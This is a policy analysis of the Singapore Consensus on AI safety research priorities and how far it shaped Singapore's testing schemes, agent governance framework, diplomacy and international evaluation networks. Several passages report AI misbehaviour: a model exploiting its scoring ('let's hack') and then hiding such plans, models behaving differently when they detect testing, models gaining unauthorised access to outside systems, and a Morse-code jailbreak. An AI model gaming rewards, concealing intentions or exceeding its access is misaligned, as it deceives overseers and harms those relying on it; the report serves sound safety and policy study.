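# The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities and its effect on policy

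## How the Consensus was made and what it says

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a list of open technical problems in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems reliable, secure and under human control. More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries discussed a draft in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and Singapore published the result on 8 May. A second edition followed in July 2026. The list covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks or be adapted to do them. The main examples are large language models and the AI agents that companies build on them to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. The Consensus does not bind governments or companies. It matters for policy mainly because people from the United States and China, and from competing AI companies, contributed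 to a shared list of problems that safety research has not yet solved.

### Singapore after Paris

The United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Davies writes in the Euronews article *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that experts found the text too weak, and that the countries that stayed out did so because they said it lacked substance, rather than because they objected to AI safety. The next summit, in India, was a year away. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the Singapore meeting, told Davies that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He credited the Singapore government with seeing that it could correct that impression.

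In Paris, though, governments disagreed about a political declaration, while in Singapore people speaking for themselves agreed on a list of open technical problems, which is much easier. Davies describes those present as "leaders from 11 countries". *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports participants from 11 countries and states that contributors gave their views as individuals. Their participation did not mean that the US or Chinese government endorsed the list.

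Official pages disagree about the dates. The meeting was the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (ISE), part of the Singapore Conference on AI. Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, dates the meeting to 26 April in its notice of 8 May, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The regulatory news service MLex time-stamped its summary, *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025), on the morning of 8 May. A version on the preprint server arXiv followed in June, and the research organisation FAR.AI lists *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) under 25 June.

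Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which helped write the Consensus and runs the country's AI testing schemes, wrongly dates the first meeting to May 2025 on its event page, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. Yang makes the same mistake in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*. Both probably confused the date of the meeting with the date of publication.

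### Who wrote it, and from what

An eight-person planning committee produced the first draft. Its members were Dawn Song and Stuart Russell from Berkeley, Tegmark from MIT, Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj from the Mila institute in Montreal, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risks. The Consensus builds on the Report's account of what researchers know about the risks by listing the work that remains.

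Five writing coordinators handled the text: Tegmark, Sören Mindermann of Mila, Stephen Casper of MIT, and Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee of IMDA. The Singapore government therefore helped prepare the text as well as paying for the venue, which matters when assessing the document's effect on Singapore's own rules.

The committee compiled the draft largely from existing agendas. Song and colleagues name the International AI Safety Report and thirteen other sources, including research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, work by the UK's AI safety institute and the US standards agency NIST, and several long academic surveys. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending and revised it over several rounds, using written comments and discussion at the meeting. The Consensus appeared only twelve days after the meeting, so most of its content was probably in place beforehand.

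Song and colleagues do not describe a vote or a threshold of agreement. They say they tried to capture "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". They acknowledge that the field uses the same words in incompatible ways, so they include a glossary that defines each term as they use it, and they do not claim that other people's definitions are worse.

The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI; researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory; civil servants from Singapore; and people from the OECD and the EU's AI Office. Agreement across such a mixed group is informative even if the research priorities were already familiar.

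### Three kinds of unsolved problem

The 2025 edition sorts research into risk assessment, development and control. This division is based on defence in depth, the safety engineering idea that a system needs several safeguards because any one of them may fail.

Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. Much of the difficulty is in measurement. A high test score may reflect skill at taking tests, may not predict performance in real use, or may not measure the trait the testers had in mind, such as a tendency to deceive. Song and colleagues point out that small changes in experimental design can produce very different readings of an AI system's values. Until measurement improves, developers and regulators can only compensate with wide safety margins.

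Testers can show that a model is able to do something harmful, but Song and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. One model gave bomb-making instructions to users who wrote in Morse code, and researchers learned of this only after the model's release.

Outside testers also need access to models. Ideally, this access is double-blind: the tester cannot copy the model, and the developer cannot see which tests the tester runs. Researchers know this is possible, but they have not settled how much access each kind of test requires, and much of the engineering is unfinished.

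Development covers building the system, in the order of conventional safety engineering: state what the system should do, check that this is what people need, build it, and verify the result. Even the first step is hard. Developers train a model by rewarding it for measurable results, and the model may find ways to earn the reward without doing the task. In one case that Song and colleagues describe, a model wrote "let's hack" and then exploited weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to conceal them. Better scoring rules fix one loophole at a time, and nobody knows how to write down everything a person intends. People's wishes also change and contradict each other. The problem is harder with many people. Song and colleagues call disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and suggest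 handling it with procedures similar to voting.

This part also covers the problem of open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and alter. A developer can train such a model to refuse harmful requests, but in 2025 a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data often undid that training. In verification, a formal proof can guarantee that software meets a specification, provided that the assumptions hold. Engineers have used such proofs for decades, but the methods do not yet extend to large language models.

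Control research covers how to monitor AI systems already in use and how to intervene when they misbehave. Part of this resembles ordinary cybersecurity and content moderation, where the difficulties are mostly practical ones of cost, false alarms and adoption. The harder problem is how people, or weaker AI systems that they trust, can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Song and colleagues cite Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller generally needs to be at least as complex as the thing it controls. If that holds for AI, there is a limit to how capable a system people can supervise, and it is not yet known how far technical help can raise that limit. The 2025 section on control also covered tracking AI models and AI-made content across society, and ended with a single paragraph on how institutions might withstand AI-related shocks.

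### Areas of mutual interest

Song and colleagues argue that rival AI developers have reason to share some safety research, just as Boeing and Airbus exchange safety information while competing for orders. A crash damages confidence in flying, and neither company gains much advantage by keeping safety lessons to itself. They use the term "area of mutual interest" for AI safety research whose results developers would benefit from sharing widely. Their examples include agreed risk thresholds (the point at which a danger calls for action), shared records of serious incidents, and lessons about which risk-management practices fail.

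For support they turn to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a paper from the same month as the meeting. It identifies four ways in which a state could lose by cooperating with a rival:

- The joint work could push dangerous capabilities forward everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology.
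- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then apply these risks to four candidate areas and judge two of them easier than the rest. One is verification, meaning methods for checking claims about an AI system or a data centre. Such methods can often confirm facts that all parties already know without revealing more. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states accept surveillance flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A rival might still try to build a back door into the checking tools, so the paper proposes developing them in public and paying people to find flaws. The other easier area is shared protocols, such as common formats for reporting incidents. These mostly record common knowledge, though states do try to shape standards to their own advantage.

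Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations were judged harder, because computing power has many uses besides safety, and tests of whether AI can help with biological or nuclear weapons involve state secrets.

The Consensus relies on this paper slightly more than is justified. Song and colleagues cite it for the view that "risk evaluations" are promising ground for cooperation, but Bucknall and colleagues found evaluations to be one of the two more difficult areas. Song and colleagues do concede elsewhere that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The paper also weighs only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits to later work, so it cannot show that sharing serves a developer's interest. It is not independent support either, because Bengio and Mindermann are co-authors and at least three more of its authors contributed in Singapore. The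 aircraft analogy is a reasonable argument, but nobody had tested it on AI companies.

### What changed in 2026

The second ISE took place on 17 to 19 May 2026 according to IMDA's page, or 18 to 19 May according to the resulting document. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the 2026 edition in July, together with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
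|---|---|---|
| Countries of participants | 11 | 13 |
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members |
| Parts | Risk assessment, development, control | The same, plus societal resilience |
| Guide to priorities by policy area | No | Yes |

The larger committee includes Lee of IMDA, who was one of the 2025 writing coordinators, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The contributors include staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The 2025 list had Chinese academics and laboratories but none of these companies.

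Societal resilience grew from that one closing paragraph into a fourth part of the agenda. Bengio and colleagues say they expanded it because the year's misuse and malfunctions showed that prevention alone is not enough. The new part covers reporting and responding to incidents, preparing for cyber and biological attacks, monitoring AI use across society, and building identification systems for AI agents. It also covers developers' current practice of using their strongest models internally before release, including to supervise other models. Outsiders see little of this use, and the 2025 edition hardly discussed it.

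The revision reports that open-weight models have become somewhat harder to tamper with. The best methods for removing dangerous knowledge now withstand several hundred steps of hostile retraining, whereas dozens were often enough to defeat earlier methods, but this is still a weak barrier. The revision also finds that testing has become harder, because some models have begun to recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The testing organisation Apollo Research saw so much of this in one Anthropic model, Claude 4.6, that it declined to treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

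The most interesting addition for policymakers is a short note that rearranges the research topics under seven policy areas:

- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models
- loss of control, including the oversight of AI development that is itself automated

Each entry states what is at stake and identifies the directions experts judge most urgent. The entry on biological security, for example, recommends studying how much a model helps a would-be attacker, filtering weapons-related material out of training data, and screening commercial DNA orders.

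Bengio and colleagues open the note by describing the Consensus as "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document". They then say that the note should inform research funding, standards and international coordination. The two statements are compatible, but advice on those subjects is close to policy. On child safety, the note describes the science as comparatively mature and names the main obstacles as adoption, standards and safeguards that users can remove. A government would have to require adoption or pay for it, because more research will not bring it about.

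### Objections, and the replies in the text

Song and colleagues cover only technical research and leave out research on AI policy. Yang, who compares Chinese, American and European approaches to regulation, objects to this limit because technical work aims at "safety" and lower "risk", and culture and politics shape what those words mean. A consensus on methods would then not resolve the real disagreement.

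In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues call technical solutions necessary but not sufficient, and they list balancing conflicting values as a research problem. Bengio and colleagues go further in 2026. They write that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone did not prevent them. They doubt that scientific progress is the main bottleneck. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a commentary for the OECD, IMDA staff similarly concede that Southeast Asia must also seek alignment in areas of governance that the Consensus does not cover.

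Despite these replies, Yang's objection still holds for at least one topic, agreed risk thresholds. Both editions give these as their first example of mutual interest, but neither sets one. How much risk a society should accept is the kind of question on which Yang expects governments to disagree. Still, the narrow scope very likely made agreement possible, and two governments that disagree about acceptable risk can both use a better way of measuring it.

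The organisers' page, the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, gives "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal of the meeting. The 2025 edition identifies dozens of areas without ranking them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise the objectives. Their edition singles out some topics as critical in light of the year's events, and the policy note selects from each area, but a funder could not use either to decide whether the next million dollars should go to biosecurity or to the supervision of agents. This is a weakness in a document about priorities. It also makes the Consensus easy to cite, since almost any safety project will match something on the list.

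The remaining complaint is about who took part. Contributors came from only thirteen countries, and in 2025 most of them worked in North America, Britain, China or Singapore. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people from "some, but not all, parts of the world" drafted the text, and did so in English. They also note that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and so have little part in the discussion. Acknowledging these limits does not remove them, and "global" in the title describes an ambition. The organisers have at least kept the text open to revision. Singapore's AI safety institute calls it a living document and welcomes further views.

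### How to recognise an effect on policy

The Consensus's influence is hard to trace because the committee drew on the work of organisations that the document might have influenced. If NIST announced new work on measuring AI risks, for example, that work would match a topic in the Consensus, but the committee may have taken the topic from NIST. The same problem applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and the other organisations whose agendas went into the draft. Similar content is therefore weak evidence of influence, and similar timing adds little, since many governments were working on AI safety in 2025 anyway. Influence is hardest to trace in Singapore, because IMDA helped write the document and also makes some of the policy it might have shaped.

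Stronger evidence of the Consensus's effect on policy would be an official text that cites it, money or staff that a government or funder assigned because of it, or an official's description of a decision it changed. A citation that justifies a particular measure counts for more than a mention in a list of a country's diplomatic achievements.

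## Singapore's rules, testing schemes and diplomacy

Singapore was already working on AI testing when the experts met in April 2025. IMDA introduced its Model AI Governance Framework, a guide for companies, in 2020. By Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it was also leading AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that businesses could voluntarily apply to their own systems, according to GovInsider's *The UK's AI Safety Summit takes cutting-edge AI as seriously as the climate crisis*.

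At the Paris summit in February 2025, Singapore endorsed the declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), a notice from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes three initiatives. The Global AI Assurance Pilot brought together companies that use generative AI and specialist testing firms. MDDI wanted the pilot to shape future testing standards and enlarge the market for testing by third parties, meaning anyone other than a system's developer or deployer. MDDI also released the results of an exercise in which more than 50 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries tested four language models for cultural stereotypes, in English and other languages. The third initiative was a joint test with other countries' institutes.

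Two months before the first ISE, the government already wanted independent testers, shared methods and, eventually, standards. Its later work on those subjects can therefore be explained without the Consensus.

None of these measures was binding on companies. At a panel in February 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister who heads MDDI, argued that a badly aimed requirement can slow innovation and give "a false promise to our citizens", who believe the law protects them when it does not (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). The government does legislate when it thinks the remedy is clear. Teo's example was a law introduced the year before that requires online services to remove harmful images, including AI-generated ones, once they have notice of them. For most other AI risks, the government has preferred guidance and testing.

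### From a starter kit to accredited testers

IMDA produced a starter kit for testing applications built on large language models in May 2025, the same month the Consensus came out, so it must have prepared most of the kit before it could respond to the published Consensus. Independent testers now use the kit as guidance in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which does the same sort of work as the pilot announced in Paris. By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. They included a hospital chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and dosage, and an application that offers children early emotional support.

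Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, the day the second ISE opened. The programme will recognise testing firms that can show technical competence, so that companies using AI can find a credible tester. It does not require those companies to commission a test. Teo said the government wants companies to test properly, but that they naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?" (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

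The official accounts do not link the accreditation programme to the Consensus, although the occasion suggests a connection. Teo presented accreditation as a way to give companies the confidence to adopt AI, and mentioned the Consensus only later, as a guide to research. The AI Verify Foundation's article does not mention the Consensus.

There is some overlap, since both editions of the Consensus include third-party audits among their research topics. However, its contributors worry mostly about how outsiders can get secure access to the most capable models, and whether a test is valid when the model recognises that it is being tested. Singapore's schemes test finished products such as customer-service chatbots. A firm could be very good at testing these products and have nothing to offer on the harder problems of access and test validity.

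There is also some tension between the two, because accreditation depends on someone already being able to tell a competent tester from an incompetent one, and Bengio and colleagues call AI evaluation "an emerging science and immature field". Teo's answer in February was that it is more pragmatic to use imperfect tools, admit their shortcomings and keep improving them than to have none. That is reasonable for a hospital chatbot, because a tester can check many of its answers against the hospital's own guidelines, but it would be a weaker defence of a certificate for a frontier model.

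The overlap in people is clearer than the overlap in the texts. Three of the six firms that the AI Verify Foundation names as interested in accreditation (AIDX, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan) had people among the contributors to the 2026 edition. Firms that sell testing gain when an expert document describes third-party testing as a priority, but the overlap does not show that these firms influenced the text in their favour.

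### Guidance on AI agents

The rules for AI agents are the best place to compare policy with research. IMDA launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

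The advice is that organisations should limit the risks before deploying an agent, make particular people accountable, apply technical controls, and equip users to do their share. An updated version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), came out on 20 May, the day after the second ISE closed. In it, IMDA distinguishes between the range of actions an agent can take and its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal, which together determine how much trouble it can cause. An agent that can read files but not change them has a small range of actions, however freely it plans.

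IMDA's case study of Dayos, a software firm, shows how a company can apply this. Dayos scored each type of request to its IT help desk by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent now handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. IMDA considers hard limits safer than instructions, so it prefers blocking an agent's access to a tool over telling the agent not to use it.

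The second edition of the Consensus appeared in July, two months after the update, with its companion report on agents. Bengio and colleagues organise that report around ten principles, each with a counterpart in IMDA's advice.

| Principle in the companion report (July 2026) | Related advice or warning in IMDA's framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give an agent only the tools and data its task needs |
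| Traceable identity | Give each agent a unique identity, tied to someone accountable |
| Auditability | Log actions and decisions |
| Validated deployment | Test first, then roll out gradually |
| Adversarial resilience | Work out how an attacker could compromise the system |
| Multi-agent stability | Expect agents to miscommunicate, conflict or collude |
| Runtime assurance | Monitor agents continuously while they work |
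| Interruptibility | Prepare ways to take a faulty agent offline |
| Legibility | Keep requests for human approval short and clear about the risk |
| Human oversight | Require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |

IMDA's framework came before the companion report, so the report cannot have been its source. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) shows that the January version already included limits on access to tools and data, baseline testing, and checkpoints for human approval.

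It is harder to tell whether the meeting influenced the May update. IMDA published the update immediately afterwards and added a discussion of risks from several agents working together. However, IMDA attributes the revisions to feedback from more than 60 companies, and refers readers to work by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for the multi-agent risks. Teo had also predicted in February that multi-agent systems would feature prominently at the second ISE, so the government had the topic in mind well before the meeting.

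The 2025 edition could still have influenced the framework, since it was eight months old when IMDA launched the first version. But MDDI credits the 2020 framework and feedback from government agencies and companies. The May version's long reading list includes works by AI developers, consultancies and Singapore's cybersecurity agency, but not the Consensus. IMDA does adapt its description of an agent from the International AI Safety Report, a review that the Consensus also builds on, so the framework and the Consensus could look alike even if neither influenced the other.

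There is better evidence of influence in the other direction. For each of the ten principles, Bengio and colleagues describe how governments, including those of the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, approach the issue, so existing policy was part of their material. IMDA supplied a member of the steering committee, two writing coordinators and most of the secretariat. Google, Microsoft, Dynamo AI and several other companies took part in both projects, directly or through a sister company.

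There isn't enough evidence to say that the experts copied Singapore's framework. Least privilege is a very old rule in computer security, and both groups collected current practice from the same industry. Bengio and colleagues describe the companion report as an extension from research priorities to risk management, so the ten principles are not a research agenda. They also note that the evidence for some principles is much weaker than for others, especially where many agents interact. The Consensus might still affect Singapore's rules in these weaker areas. In January MDDI said that IMDA was writing guidelines for testing agents, which will require methods that nobody has fully worked out.

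### Trust as a selling point

Teo's speech at the second ISE is the government's fullest explanation of why it supports safety research. Teo said Singapore wants to be a leading AI hub but cannot outspend the biggest spenders, so it will compete by offering a trusted environment. Teo called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". Companies and public agencies will use AI in hospitals, banks and transport only if they believe it is reliable, and a country that can provide that confidence should attract investment and talent.

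She also had a defensive reason. A few companies and countries control most advanced AI. Others may come to depend on systems they cannot fully inspect, and their officials may not know why when something goes wrong. A small country that imports AI therefore gains a lot from public research on how to test it.

In February Teo had made the same case with an aviation analogy. Singapore does not own Boeing or Airbus, but it could not run a busy international airport without caring about how manufacturers build aircraft and how airlines maintain them.

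The defensive argument is the stronger of the two. In the commercial argument, Teo said that a company choosing where to build a research centre "should" consider whether the surroundings are trusted and well governed, and that a trusted ecosystem "may ultimately" prove more attractive than a fast-moving one. These are hopes, and she gave no example of a company that had chosen Singapore for this reason. The speech is still useful as an account of motives. A government that believes these arguments would fund testing schemes and host expert meetings whatever research priorities the experts listed.

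By September 2026 Teo was considering something more formal than guidance. Lee (2026), in the Straits Times article *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, reports a LinkedIn post in which Teo described the thousands of standards and regulations that keep air passengers safe and added that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI". The post is one of the few official statements to mention the Consensus alongside Singapore's own measures. But Teo cited AI Verify, the safety institute and the governance frameworks as examples of building safeguards at home, and the ISE and the Consensus as examples of working with other countries. She did not say that the Consensus's list of research priorities had shaped any of the domestic schemes.

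### A possible UN convention

Singapore's diplomacy became more ambitious that same month, after OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. On 21 September it joined the EU and more than 20 countries in a call, led by Finland and Norway, to control frontier AI models. The signatories wanted companies to test models before deployment and allow independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider an international institution, as EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) recounts.

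Five days later Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan addressed the UN General Assembly. His words, as quoted in Garekar (2026), *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, were more tentative than that headline: "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves details for later, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan also suggested that the world may need a body to set common technical standards for AI, and cited the agencies for telecommunications and nuclear energy. He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development.

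The convention is best explained without the Consensus, though some of what Balakrishnan said resembles it. He asked for rigorous testing before deployment and for ways to intervene when autonomous systems misbehave, and he named loss of control as a risk, but many governments and AI companies were saying similar things by then. The idea of a new institution was in the call that Singapore had just signed, whereas the Consensus excluded policy research from its scope. Garekar reports no reference to the Consensus in the speech.

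### Prime Minister Wong's incident-reporting pilot

Incident reporting is a better test of the Consensus's effect on policy, because the Consensus contains both the idea and the comparison with aviation that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later used. On 28 October 2026, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway, Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what to record about each one. They would then look for a secure way to exchange reports, find out what works, and only then consider a wider system. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he drew a parallel with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents.

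The idea had appeared several times before the meeting:

- In May 2025 Song and colleagues included shared records of serious incidents among their areas of mutual interest, and compared AI developers to Boeing and Airbus.
- In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed shared incident reporting among the research directions that matter in every policy area.
- On 21 September the countries that signed the Finnish and Norwegian call asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. Wong endorsed it.
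- On 24 September Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, urged countries to agree on incident reporting.

Tan's speech is the closest match to the Consensus. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Tan, speaking at a forum on ties between Singapore and China, proposed agreement on how to evaluate models, when extra safeguards should apply, and incident reporting, "so that competition does not become recklessness". The Consensus gives agreed risk thresholds and shared incident records as examples of what rivals could share, and Tan gave much the same reason for sharing them. MDDI is the ministry responsible for IMDA, and one of its staff contributed to the 2026 edition. Some influence is quite plausible, but Lee does not report that Tan mentioned the Consensus.

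AsiaOne and EconoTimes also do not report that Wong credited the Consensus. The closest documented source for his pilot is the September call, which he had endorsed and the same two countries had organised. The aviation comparison does not show whether the pilot drew on the Consensus, because Teo had used aviation in February and again in September, and it comes easily to officials in a country that depends on its airport.

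Wong's proposal also differs from the 2025 text in who would share information. Song and colleagues explained why competing developers might exchange safety information with each other. Wong complained that knowledge about frontier models comes mostly from their developers, while the governments and businesses that use the models see failures that existing rules do not require anyone to report. He wanted those users to report too, including cases where no harm occurred. His proposal is closer to the 2026 edition, with its new part on societal resilience, than to the Boeing and Airbus argument.

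Most likely, the Consensus helped keep a familiar idea in circulation among Singaporean officials, and the summer's incidents and the September call turned it into a proposal. A briefing paper or speech citing the Consensus as the source would change that judgment. The practical result so far is small. Participation would be voluntary, and according to EconoTimes, Finland and Norway promised further talks among experts but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

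### Did the Consensus shape policy or express it?

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA staff describe the Consensus as a powerful tool for governments that want to build safety into their AI strategies, because it offers a common research roadmap and a shared vocabulary that countries could use to coordinate research and regulation. They give no example of a Singaporean rule that changed as a result, and there is no obvious one among the domestic measures since then.

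On the other reading, Singapore had already decided to compete on trust, and hosting the Consensus was one way of doing so. The dates fit this reading better. The government already preferred testing and guidance before the first ISE, and the framework for agents came before the companion report. The government's recent update to its national AI strategy lists its standing as a credible partner on AI governance as an achievement, and a document that brings American and Chinese experts together under Singapore's name adds to that standing.

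The wording of the Consensus also resembles Singapore's policy language. The Singapore Consensus states that a trusted ecosystem will let people embrace AI with confidence and give "maximal space for innovation". In January, MDDI had described Singapore's approach as one with guardrails that still provides "space for innovation". Similar phrases alone are weak evidence of Singapore's influence, but IMDA's staff helped to write both texts.

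The second reading therefore fits Singapore's domestic rules better, though it may miss influence that was never cited. Teo said that governments need enough technical expertise to judge risks for themselves, and that without it "we are sunk". IMDA's officials must have learned a good deal about what tests can and cannot establish from two rounds of drafting with researchers from the leading laboratories. If that knowledge led them to make the framework for agents more careful, the Consensus process affected policy before the text was finished.

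## AI safety institutes and other international bodies

Outside Singapore, the most likely users of the Singapore Consensus's list of unsolved technical problems are other governments' AI safety institutes. Their main forum is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

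The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, five months before the first ISE. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to reduce those risks. This mission was broad enough to cover nearly everything in the Consensus. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the name and concentrated on measuring and evaluating AI, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Most of the Network's work now falls under risk assessment, which is only one part of the Consensus.

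### Which institutes took part

Six of the ten members had institute staff among the contributors in 2025. The table shows the number of contributors who listed a national AI safety institute or the EU's AI Office as their affiliation.

| Network member | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 2 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |
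| Singapore | 1 | 0 |
| Australia, Canada, Kenya, United States | 0 | 0 |

The fall in the institutes' involvement in 2026 is smaller than it looks, because IMDA staff took part in both years and a researcher from Inria, France's national computing institute, contributed to the second edition. Still, the institutes did not become more involved as the project grew.

Neither list includes the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST. The only American official Song and colleagues list in 2025 worked for New York City's technology office.

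### The Network's own documents

The Network's publications since May 2025 show little sign that institute staff used the Consensus in their joint work. The December 2025 notice of the Network's new name does not mention the Consensus, and neither does *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published for the Network in February 2026. The "consensus" in that title is the members' own agreement on eight points, such as setting a clear objective before testing, publishing methods so that others can repeat the work, and checking how models perform in different languages and cultures. The statement also lists five open questions, including how much evaluators should disclose about methods that could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

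In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, the Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is a practical manual for third-party testers. Much of it concerns capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to find out what a model can really do. A tester who keeps adjusting until the score rises may end up measuring the adjustments, so the Network recommends splitting the test questions into separate sets:

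- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompts and settings
- the remaining 20–30% for the final score, which the tester does not look at beforehand

The manual covers several of the same topics as the Consensus. It warns that a test may not measure what its designers intended, that models may cheat, and that they may behave differently when they notice they are being tested. It says testers should report any case where a model writes that it is being tested. A model may also notice without writing so, and the Network considers measuring this unspoken awareness an open research problem. The manual leaves out tests of agents, of safeguards, and of how much a model would help a would-be attacker, which include much of what the Consensus contributors found hardest.

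The manual's 27 references do not include the Consensus. The Network says it built mostly on a NIST guide to automated testing, and it repeatedly refers readers to work by UK AISI. The Consensus committee had also drawn on NIST and UK AISI, so the topics that the two documents share probably come from the same sources.

Singapore did influence the manual, but through its testing guidance. The Network cites IMDA's starter kit for advice on choosing metrics, setting the number of trials and picking an automated grader. It also lists IMDA's framework for AI agents in its references and recommends Singapore's Moonshot testing software alongside Britain's Inspect. By 24 July, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, had presented the manual to Australian readers, so IMDA's advice has reached testers outside Singapore.

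A manual has little reason to cite a research agenda, because a list of unsolved problems doesn't help someone decide how many times to run a test. The omission is harder to explain in Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), an article for the Network published in the same month as the second edition. It has a section on open research questions, such as how to compare results from systems in different settings. It links to IMDA's starter kit, agent framework and testing Sandbox, but not to the Consensus. If Singapore's own institute does not use the document when it writes about research gaps, other institutes are unlikely to be using it much.

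UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's plan to agree on further best practices, particularly for agents. This is the next chance for the Network to take up the Consensus, which now has a companion report on agents.

### Joint tests before and after the Consensus

Joint testing was well under way before the first ISE. The results on cultural stereotypes that MDDI released at the Paris summit came from a "red-teaming" challenge, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. IMDA ran the challenge in November and December 2024. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 350 participants. MDDI's figure of more than 50 probably leaves out people who took part online. In February 2025, Singapore and Japan released a joint report on model safety in different languages,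 which Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* (2025) places under the Network.

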